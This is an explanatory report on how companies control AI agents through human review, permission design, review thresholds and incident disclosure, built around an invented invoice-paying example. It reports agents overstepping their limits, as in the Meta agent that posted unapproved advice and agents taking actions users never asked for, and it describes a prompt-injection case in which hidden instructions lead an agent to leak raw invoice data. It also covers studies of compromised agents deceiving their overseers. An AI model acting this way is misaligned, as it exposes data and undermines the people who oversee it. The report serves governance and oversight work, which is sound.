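# Human review, safety by design and incident disclosure as corporate controls for AI agents

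## AI agents in companies and the controls placed on them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it, such as payment systems, databases or email accounts. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, handle IT requests and process documents. Because agents can act, they can mistakenly pay the wrong account, delete a file or make a customer a promise that the company must then keep or break. Companies therefore place controls on their agents, from requiring a person to approve large payments to adding contract clauses that decide who bears a loss.

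### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot receives a question and returns text. If an accounts clerk pastes in an invoice and asks whether it matches the order, the chatbot answers, but the clerk still has to pay or refuse the invoice. An agent assigned to pay invoices opens the mailbox, reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares the two, enters the payment and reads the bank's reply. If the bank has rejected the payment, the agent tries something else.

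Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an AI agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does the planning. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot, for example, move money by itself. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

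What an agent can do depends on the other parts. Its instructions set out its role and procedure. Its memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, such as a supplier's move in March. Tools connect it to other systems, and permissions determine what each tool can do there. For example, a tool can change a supplier's bank account number only if it has permission to write to the supplier database.

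The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps. For example, a software agent that may read every file to find a fault, but change none, has a good deal of autonomy and a small range of actions. An agent that needs approval at each step has little autonomy, even if it may browse the web and rewrite files.

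Definitions differ on whether an agent must work without people. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued by the cyber security agencies of five countries and available from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes agents as acting without human intervention. IMDA treats human involvement as something a company can increase or reduce. This view is more useful for a company, because an approval step does not remove an agent's access to a payment system.

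Some systems are borderline cases, and what they can change matters more than whether they are called agents. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has a system that reads clients' tax filings and company reports and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. IMDA presents it as agentic, but it runs only when a fixed workflow starts it, and staff must approve what it writes. It produces a draft and changes nothing else, so it is at the edge of the definition above or just outside it.

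### How widely companies use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, a stage beyond experiments and pilots. The share was 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. The share was much lower within any single function: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

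These figures probably overstate use in ordinary businesses. More than a third of the respondents worked for billion-dollar organisations, and nearly nine in ten reported regular use of some kind of AI. By contrast, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses US Census data to put AI use at about 18% of US firms as of April 2026. Firm size explains part of the gap. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) charted the Census figures released in October and found 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees.

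The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only 10% of those used it extensively. The British and American figures both count AI of any kind, so they give a rough upper limit on the use of agents but do not measure it directly.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found two main ways companies use agents. Internally, agents help staff with work that a person or a program can check afterwards, especially code. In customer-facing work, companies limit agents to narrow, high-volume jobs, such as using a handbook to answer queries or extracting data from submitted documents. An agent that both reads invoices and pays them goes beyond either use.

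### An invented example, and the parties to it

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong and costs €120,000 a year in licence fees. Over 250 working days, it pays 500,000 invoices at a licence fee of 24 cents each and makes 500 errors, an average of two a day. An error might be a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a transfer to a fraudster.

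The choice of controls depends on how errors are spread over time as well as on their average rate. If errors were independent, the chance of a day without any would be 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%, and they would arrive steadily in small numbers. But errors may well come in clusters. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread it on every invoice that supplier sends. The same 500 errors could then fall within a day or two, and a control that can handle two errors a day may be useless against several hundred.

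Several parties are involved in each payment. The model provider trains the language model, and the agent vendor builds the invoice product around it. An integrator, which may be a consultancy or the vendor's own engineers, connects the product to the deployer's accounts and sets its permissions. The deployer is the company that uses the agent in its own business. The agent's actions also affect customers or, here, a supplier who goes unpaid and has no contract with the vendor or the model provider. "Provider" and "vendor" both refer to any company that builds or sells the agent or the model inside it.

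One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer, as is an AI developer that uses its own agents internally. When different companies hold the roles, each has only part of the relevant information. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine the Act and argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of these parties knows. In the invoice company's case, the model provider knows that it has released a new version of the model but not that the model reads invoices, while the deployer sees the invoices but may never hear of the new version. IMDA holds that the deployer is still accountable, and that it should use its contracts to settle each party's obligations and to obtain features such as logs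 of the agent's actions.

### What the board does and what management does

IMDA puts directors and senior executives in one group, which sets the goals for agents, their permitted uses and how problems are escalated. This grouping leaves open which decisions belong to the board itself. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for ways to break them.

Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a law firm's guide for Australian directors, separate the board's role from management's more sharply. The board agrees on "bright lines", things that no agent may do on its own, such as irreversible transactions above a set value. Management builds the safeguards that enforce them. In the invoice company, the board might rule that no agent may change a supplier's bank details. Management would then remove that permission from the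 agent's account, try to make the change from that account, and report to the board that the attempt failed. Directors need this evidence that the restriction works, even if they don't understand how it is implemented.

Directors also have a legal reason to ask for it. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them. They must also respond to its warnings, although courts find a breach only where directors acted in bad faith.

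### What counts as a control

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, and that someone can check is working. For example, a payment system may have a limit that rejects transfers above €10,000, which a tester can check by submitting a payment of €10,001. A policy that tells staff to use AI responsibly is not a control, because no test could show whether it had stopped anything.

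A written instruction to the model never to pay more than €10,000 is a weak control. The company can test it a thousand times, but the model may respond differently to the next invoice, so the tests can show how often the instruction works but cannot guarantee that it will. IMDA advises companies to block an agent's access to a tool outright rather than instruct the agent not to use it, and to add monitoring or human review wherever a limit is not certain to hold.

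Preventive controls act before a failure. Detective controls reveal a failure that is under way or has already happened. Corrective controls stop it, repair the damage or make up the loss. An off switch is a corrective control. Evans and colleagues want people without technical knowledge to be able to use it, and they want companies to test it like any other emergency measure. The main controls on agents can be grouped roughly as follows.

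| Control | Kind | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before an action | Preventive | A clerk approves each payment above a set amount |
| Safety by design | Preventive | The agent's account cannot change bank details |
| Monitoring for drift and abuse | Detective | An alert reaches the finance team when payments to one supplier suddenly double |
| Incident disclosure | Corrective | The company warns affected suppliers and, where the law requires it, a regulator |
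| Allocation of liability | Corrective | The contract obliges the vendor to repay part of a loss |

Some of these classifications are approximate. Whether human review prevents, detects or corrects errors depends on when it happens. A person who watches payments go out and can halt them detects and corrects errors, but can prevent only those payments not yet sent. Disclosure corrects a problem only if the recipient can act on the information. A liability clause shifts the loss from one company to another without recovering money sent to the wrong account, though a vendor that has to pay for errors may take more care to avoid them.

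Reid and colleagues divide the field differently. They group detection with recovery, since both act once a failure has begun, and add two categories. Assurance activities check whether the other controls work. Foundational controls, such as logs and a separate identity for each agent, are the ones the other controls depend on. This last category is useful because if the invoice company cannot tell which agent made which payment, its monitoring has very little information to use.

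### Why older software controls fit agents badly

Companies have controlled software for decades. They test a program before release, approve each later change, give every account a role, require a second person to sign off payments and reconcile the books every month. Reid and colleagues point out that much of this carries over to agents, including narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit trails. But these controls were designed for predictable software and slow-working people, and an agent can be as fast as payroll software and as unpredictable as a new clerk.

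Agents work fast enough to repeat an error many times before anyone notices. If a fault appears on the first of the month and the company reconciles its books on the last, the invoice agent will have made some 40,000 payments in between. Reid and colleagues add that copies of an agent all share its flaws, whereas human clerks would make different mistakes. Errors also carry over into later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, and the orders that follow are too large or too small.

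Agents can also receive more permissions than a task requires. An ordinary account has a fixed role, and the program's screens restrict what its user can do. An agent needs different access for different tasks, and the easy solution is to grant all of it at once. Evans and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that may also end up with the technical access to approve expenses unless someone defines its limits. IMDA notes that existing access systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different rights or starts other agents. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, so they can do nearly everything a person at that computer could.

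Testing before release relies on an agent behaving the same way in later use as it did in the test. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and lose track of long tasks, as Reid and colleagues note, and a model provider may replace the model without telling the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first version sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Newer models have since replaced those, so the losses are no guide to current error rates, but it still matters to deployers that success in one office did not predict the result in the next.

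Finally, much of the older practice relies on being able to undo errors by restoring a backup or reversing an entry. That works as long as the error stays inside the company's own systems. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move them, with one that sends emails to outsiders, and warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it has triggered an obligation such as a contract or a sale. The invoice company can correct its own ledger in a minute, but to recover a payment from a stranger's account it needs a bank's help, and the money must still be there.

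## Which decisions are material enough to need a human

A company may never recover a mistaken payment, so it has good reason to check payments before they go out. It can rarely check them all, so it has to choose which ones need human review. A material decision is an agent's decision or action whose possible consequences are serious enough that company policy requires human review. Materiality depends on how bad the result could be if the agent is wrong, not on how hard the task is. A routine transfer of €900,000 is material, while a €12 invoice is not, even if it is so smudged that the agent struggles to read it.

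Companies broadly accept that some decisions need a human. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 40% of whom rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical to trusting agents. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, a vendor in this field. It is harder to determine which decisions have a high impact, and the survey leaves that question open.

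### Two legal ideas that sound similar

"Material" also has a meaning in US securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. That test governs what a company tells its investors. A mistaken payment of €60,000 would hardly interest the investors of a large company, but the company may still want a person to check such a payment before it is made.

The second idea comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has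 explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people, so it does not cover a €2 million payment to the wrong company. But a company cannot avoid it by setting a high threshold for human review, because a serious effect on one applicant is enough to trigger it. Where an exception applies, a person may intervene after the decision, at the applicant's request, whereas a company's own policy can require approval beforehand.

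In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant and the bank generally lacks the information to do so.

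A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's finding of fact. The outcome might therefore differ where lenders actually weigh a score against other evidence. Still, the court's reasoning could apply beyond credit agencies. If an agent ranks job applicants and a manager nearly always follows the ranking, the ranking may still fall under Article 22 even though the manager signs off on it.

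Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament's is not due until February. The existing article applies until the two sides agree on a text.

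### The usual tests

The amount of money is the easiest test to apply, because a payment system can compare it with a limit without judgement. But the amount is only a rough guide to the loss. If the invoice agent pays a regular supplier €80,000 twice, the supplier will probably return the second payment, whereas €8,000 sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

That difference is reversibility, and a company should consider whether the consequences can be undone as well as the action. An administrator can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but anyone who has already read salary data will still know it. The time it takes to notice an error also matters, since a bank may be able to stop a transfer within the hour but not a week later.

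Effects on individuals can be serious even when the sums are small. A self-employed supplier may need a payment to cover the rent, while a multinational will barely notice if it arrives a month late. In recruitment, according to IMDA, the software company X0PA uses agents to score and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and hiring managers.

A small sum can also come with a far larger legal commitment. Suppose the agent has to accept a supplier's new terms before it can download a €200 invoice. Accepting them might bind the company for three years, but a test based on the invoice amount would not flag the decision for review. IMDA includes actions that may trigger liability among those that can require approval.

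An agent's access to sensitive systems matters because of what it could do with that access. For example, according to IMDA, the Chinese technology company Tencent lets its coding agent, CodeBuddy, read files freely by default but requires approval for it to edit them, run commands or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts for one session. Users can relax these settings for a prototype, but projects with access to secrets or live systems need stricter ones.

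The remaining test is who will see the result. A colleague can correct a wrong figure in an internal draft, but the same figure in a message to every customer may cause harm before anyone notices it. The example of low-risk use in *Beyond The Sandbox*, a Corporate Board Member article for directors, is an agent that only reads and does not write or publish anything externally.

### From tests to tiers

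A company can combine these tests by sorting an agent's actions into four tiers.

| Tier | What people do | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Do the task themselves | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Approve first | Approve or reject the action before it happens | Payments above €50,000; new contract terms |
| Act and report | Check a report or a sample soon afterwards | Smaller payments that match an order |
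| Act freely | Consult the log only if a problem arises | Looking up a purchase order |

An action should go into the strictest tier that any single test would put it in. Averaging the scores would be dangerous because some risky actions would score low on most tests. A change of bank details, for example, moves no money, binds nobody and is invisible outside the company, but it makes fraud possible.

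IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems.

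Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but IMDA gives no error rates, so the example cannot show whether the requests are in the right tiers. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An attacker who obtains one may have two weeks to copy files before the next audit, and locking the account at that point would not get the files back.

### What a threshold costs

The *Beyond The Sandbox* article lists payments among the very high-risk actions for which boards must insist on human approval. If the invoice company's staff spent ten minutes reviewing each of its 2,000 daily payments, the reviews would take 333 hours a day. The company would need about 42 full-time clerks to supervise an agent that costs €120,000 a year.

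A threshold makes the work manageable. If 2% of payments exceed €50,000, a person has to review 40 a day, which takes about 6.7 hours, or most of one clerk's day. The table shows what happens when the company lowers the threshold, assuming a reviewer costs €40 an hour. The shares of payments are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Review payments above | Share of payments | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Cost a year |
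|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 2% | 40 | 6.7 | €67,000 |
| €10,000 | 10% | 200 | 33.3 | €333,000 |
| €5,000 | 20% | 400 | 66.7 | €667,000 |
| €0 | 100% | 2,000 | 333.3 | €3.3 million |

Whether a lower threshold is worth the money depends on the losses it would prevent. At one error in 1,000 payments, a reviewer must check 1,000 payments on average to find one error, and those checks cost about €6,670. If the company lost the full amount of every wrong payment and reviewers caught every error, reviewing any payment above €6,670 would save money on average.

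Neither assumption is realistic. The break-even amount is the cost of one review divided by the product of the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the share of an uncaught wrong payment that the company loses. One review costs €6.67. If reviewers catch two thirds of errors and the company loses a fifth of each wrong payment after recoveries, the break-even amount is €6.67 ÷ (0.001 × 2/3 × 1/5), or about €50,000. If reviewers catch only one third, it rises to about €100,000, so the right threshold depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

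The calculation assumes errors are equally likely in payments of every size, so about 490 of the year's 500 errors are in payments below €50,000, which nobody reviews in advance. The threshold limits large single losses but leaves most errors to other controls.

### Hard cases

A fixed limit encourages people to keep payments below it. A supplier owed €120,000 can send three invoices for €40,000 each, perhaps innocently or perhaps because a fraudster has learned the limit. The company can add up payments to the same bank account over, say, 30 days, but a simple running total would also trigger a review of an honest supplier who sends forty invoices for €2,000 each. Adding up payments by purchase order, or comparing the total with the supplier's usual monthly total, would raise fewer false alarms.

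Many trivial decisions can add up to a material one without anyone trying to evade a limit. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, imagines a procurement agent that renegotiates contracts at scale for small gains until a critical supplier collapses. Each renegotiation does what the company asked for, and a reviewer seeing them one by one might approve them all. It is better to review the rule that the agent follows. A person can approve the savings target once, together with a limit on how much the agent may take from any one supplier in a year, and look again when the agent reaches that limit.

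A harmless step can also make a later harm possible. Suppose the invoice agent may update a supplier's contact email address but not its bank details. A fraudster gets it to change the address. A month later, the fraudster asks a clerk to change the bank details. The clerk follows the procedure and sends a confirmation request to the new address, where the fraudster confirms the change and so receives the money. Elsayed and Jones heard of a similar weakness from a governance professional in healthcare. An employee with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then obtain the records through the agent.

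To catch such cases, a company has to classify each action by what that action makes possible. Any record that another control depends on, such as the contact address, should count as a sensitive system. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping workflows to see where untrusted data can travel. This mapping takes effort, and a company with many connected agents may never finish it.

The last case is advice that an employee follows. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Mann first reported the incident in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) recounts that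 an employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and that for almost two hours Meta employees had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

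Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee could have avoided the incident with further checks. That is also why most of the usual tests for human review would have missed the agent's post. The post moved no money, made no binding commitments, changed no permissions and was visible only inside the company. A person carried out the harmful change, so a human might have seemed to be in control already.

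One remedy is to give advice the same tier as the action it recommends. The SCHUFA ruling similarly treats a score as a decision when others rely strongly on it. But employees ask agents for advice all day, so a company could apply this only to a few subjects, such as access rights and live systems. The other is to require a second person to approve the change itself, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it. This is easier to enforce, because the system that holds the access rights can reject any change that lacks a second approval.

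### How often people are involved in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of how companies involve people in the work of AI agents. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the interface through which its customers' software uses its Claude models. Claude classified each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

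These figures are less reassuring than they look, because "involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than approving the action. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The estimates may also miss some human review, since Anthropic cannot see reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from tests. The data cover one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

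The sample also counts calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for more than an agent that makes one payment. If the invoice agent needs ten calls per invoice and the last one is the payment, 10% of its calls are hard to reverse, about twelve times the average in the study. Because Anthropic could not link calls into longer sequences, it could not have detected a payment split into smaller ones, or a step that was harmless in itself but led to harm later.

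Read-only access is not always low-risk. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 4.4 to calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records, and 3.6 to calls that released fixes to live web applications. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

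People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result before they release it. The finding is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but it gives little reason to drop approval for a few large payments.

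### Unusual cases below the threshold

Thresholds fixed in advance can miss unusual cases. If a supplier has charged €300 a month for years and then sends an invoice for €3,000, the amount is far below the €50,000 threshold, but an experienced clerk would ask why it had changed. IMDA therefore lists atypical behaviour as a separate reason to require human approval, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The invoice company could hold any payment more than three times a supplier's usual amount. Similarly, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for a download command that looks suspicious, even if an engineer has permanently approved that type of command.

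These rules still depend on someone anticipating the right kind of oddity. Developers can also train an agent to stop and ask when it is unsure. Anthropic does this with Claude, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But most of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, and sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

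Escalation on uncertainty can miss a forged invoice that looks routine, because the agent may not flag it as uncertain. The safest arrangement lets an agent's uncertainty move an action into a stricter tier but never lets its confidence move one into a looser tier. Escalation also adds work and delay. If the invoice agent flagged 1% of its payments, reviewers would have 20 more to check each day, which would add 3.3 hours to the 6.7 they already spend. IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default when no reviewer is available, so a payment flagged on Friday evening would have to wait until Monday.

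## Human review: what it requires and how often it catches errors

Holding a payment for review makes it safer only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The review threshold calculation assumed that reviewers catch one third or two thirds of errors. In 2026 experiments with AI agents, people stopped between 14% and 76% of bad actions. Much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers could see and how rare the bad actions were.

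### Before, during, after and in advance

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. At the invoice company, a clerk opens each payment above €50,000 and releases or rejects it. No money leaves until the clerk releases it, but the agent can't make these payments faster than the clerk reviews them.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. If the invoice agent spreads its 2,000 payments over an eight-hour day, one goes out about every 14 seconds. Nobody can check an invoice in that time, so the person watching can only react to unusual patterns, such as a burst of payments to one supplier.

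A person can also review finished actions, from a log or a sample. This is too late to prevent an error, but the company may still be able to recover lost money. Companies sometimes use the terms for human review loosely. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks describes an agent that repairs a network at 2 a.m. and a person who reads a summary in the morning. Nispel calls this "human on the loop", although the person reads the summary too late to stop the repair. In a second version of the story, the agent makes three further changes that the log does not show, and the person assumes that all is well.

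The fourth possibility is to set limits before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory oversight in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A responsible person writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations should guide it and when it must hand a decision back. After a run, that person inspects the record and revises the limits. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline on its own, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision at short notice. A reviewer approving one refusal at a time would probably never see this pattern, but a standing rule that the agent must hand back the decision before refusing the same student a second time would reveal it.

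Baum and colleagues intend such limits to supplement approval, since the limits determine when a person must review. Their case is philosophical, and its obvious weakness is that nobody can write a rule for a problem nobody has foreseen. They propose to keep revising the rules, but some harm may occur before a revision.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. Those who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked only about 40%.

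The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomised experiment. Still, a company that sets limits in advance should count how many of them settle whether the agent may act and how many only postpone that decision.

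### What a reviewer needs

Approval means little unless the reviewer has the information, competence, authority and time to refuse. The invoice clerk needs to see the invoice, the order and the supplier's payment history, not just a request to approve €62,000 for supplier 418. The clerk also needs to know what a normal invoice from that supplier looks like. Authority means the clerk can reject a payment without first persuading a manager, and without being reprimanded if the payment turns out to be fine. Time is the easiest condition to lose. If the number of payments doubles and the staff stays the same, a clerk who had ten minutes for each payment now has five.

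The EU's AI Act makes some of this law for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 covers design, which is mainly the provider's task. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must reach the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

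Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article mentions the reviewer's time, though "support" could include it. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a company could satisfy much of the wording with a reviewer who catches very few.

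These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mostly on its intended use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that pays suppliers' invoices probably would not, so the invoice company would set its own policy on human review.

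### The argument for review, and older doubts about it

Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer sees the action, can recognise a bad one, is willing to stop it, and stays attentive through all the harmless ones. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop 41% of bad actions (0.8 to the power of 4).

Doubts about these premises are much older than AI agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same argument to agents and add research on automation bias. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot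 provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. Researchers have since tested people who oversee agents, and their results are relevant to each premise.

### Seeing the action

A reviewer can examine a harmful action without recognizing the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

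Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens. With a plain prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and showing the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, on the screen that also linked the earlier steps to the pending one in a single statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

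Most of the gain came from the added information. The last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance because the sample was small. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds on the best screen, compared with 16 on the plain one, and people wrongly rejected 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8%. If the invoice clerk rejected good payments at that rate, about six good payments would be delayed each day, or about 140 for every real error that came up.

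Often nobody reviews an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analyses 290 reports involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude Code users often let the agent run commands without asking them first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

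### Recognising a bad one

Showing people more of an agent's work does not always help them find its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to work with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots, and participants could step in at any time. Participants working with the agent still got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

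The researchers then built a clearer display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve more people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The samples are small and come from one product, but they give a company reason to distrust reviewers' own reports that a new display has improved their reviews.

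Deliberate deception is even harder to spot. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Experts did worse than others in some of the scenarios.

### Being willing to stop it

Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action but still approved many that the task did not call for. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action separately, 30 let the agent phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do. Twelve let it read private messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Yan counted such actions as excessive even if the participant wanted them, so some people may have approved them because they liked the idea.

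An employee who reviews payments has a policy to apply and less room for personal taste, but still faces pressure to approve. Approval takes a click, while rejection may mean calling an impatient supplier and explaining the decision to the boss. A company that measures its clerks by payments cleared per hour adds to that pressure.

### Staying attentive

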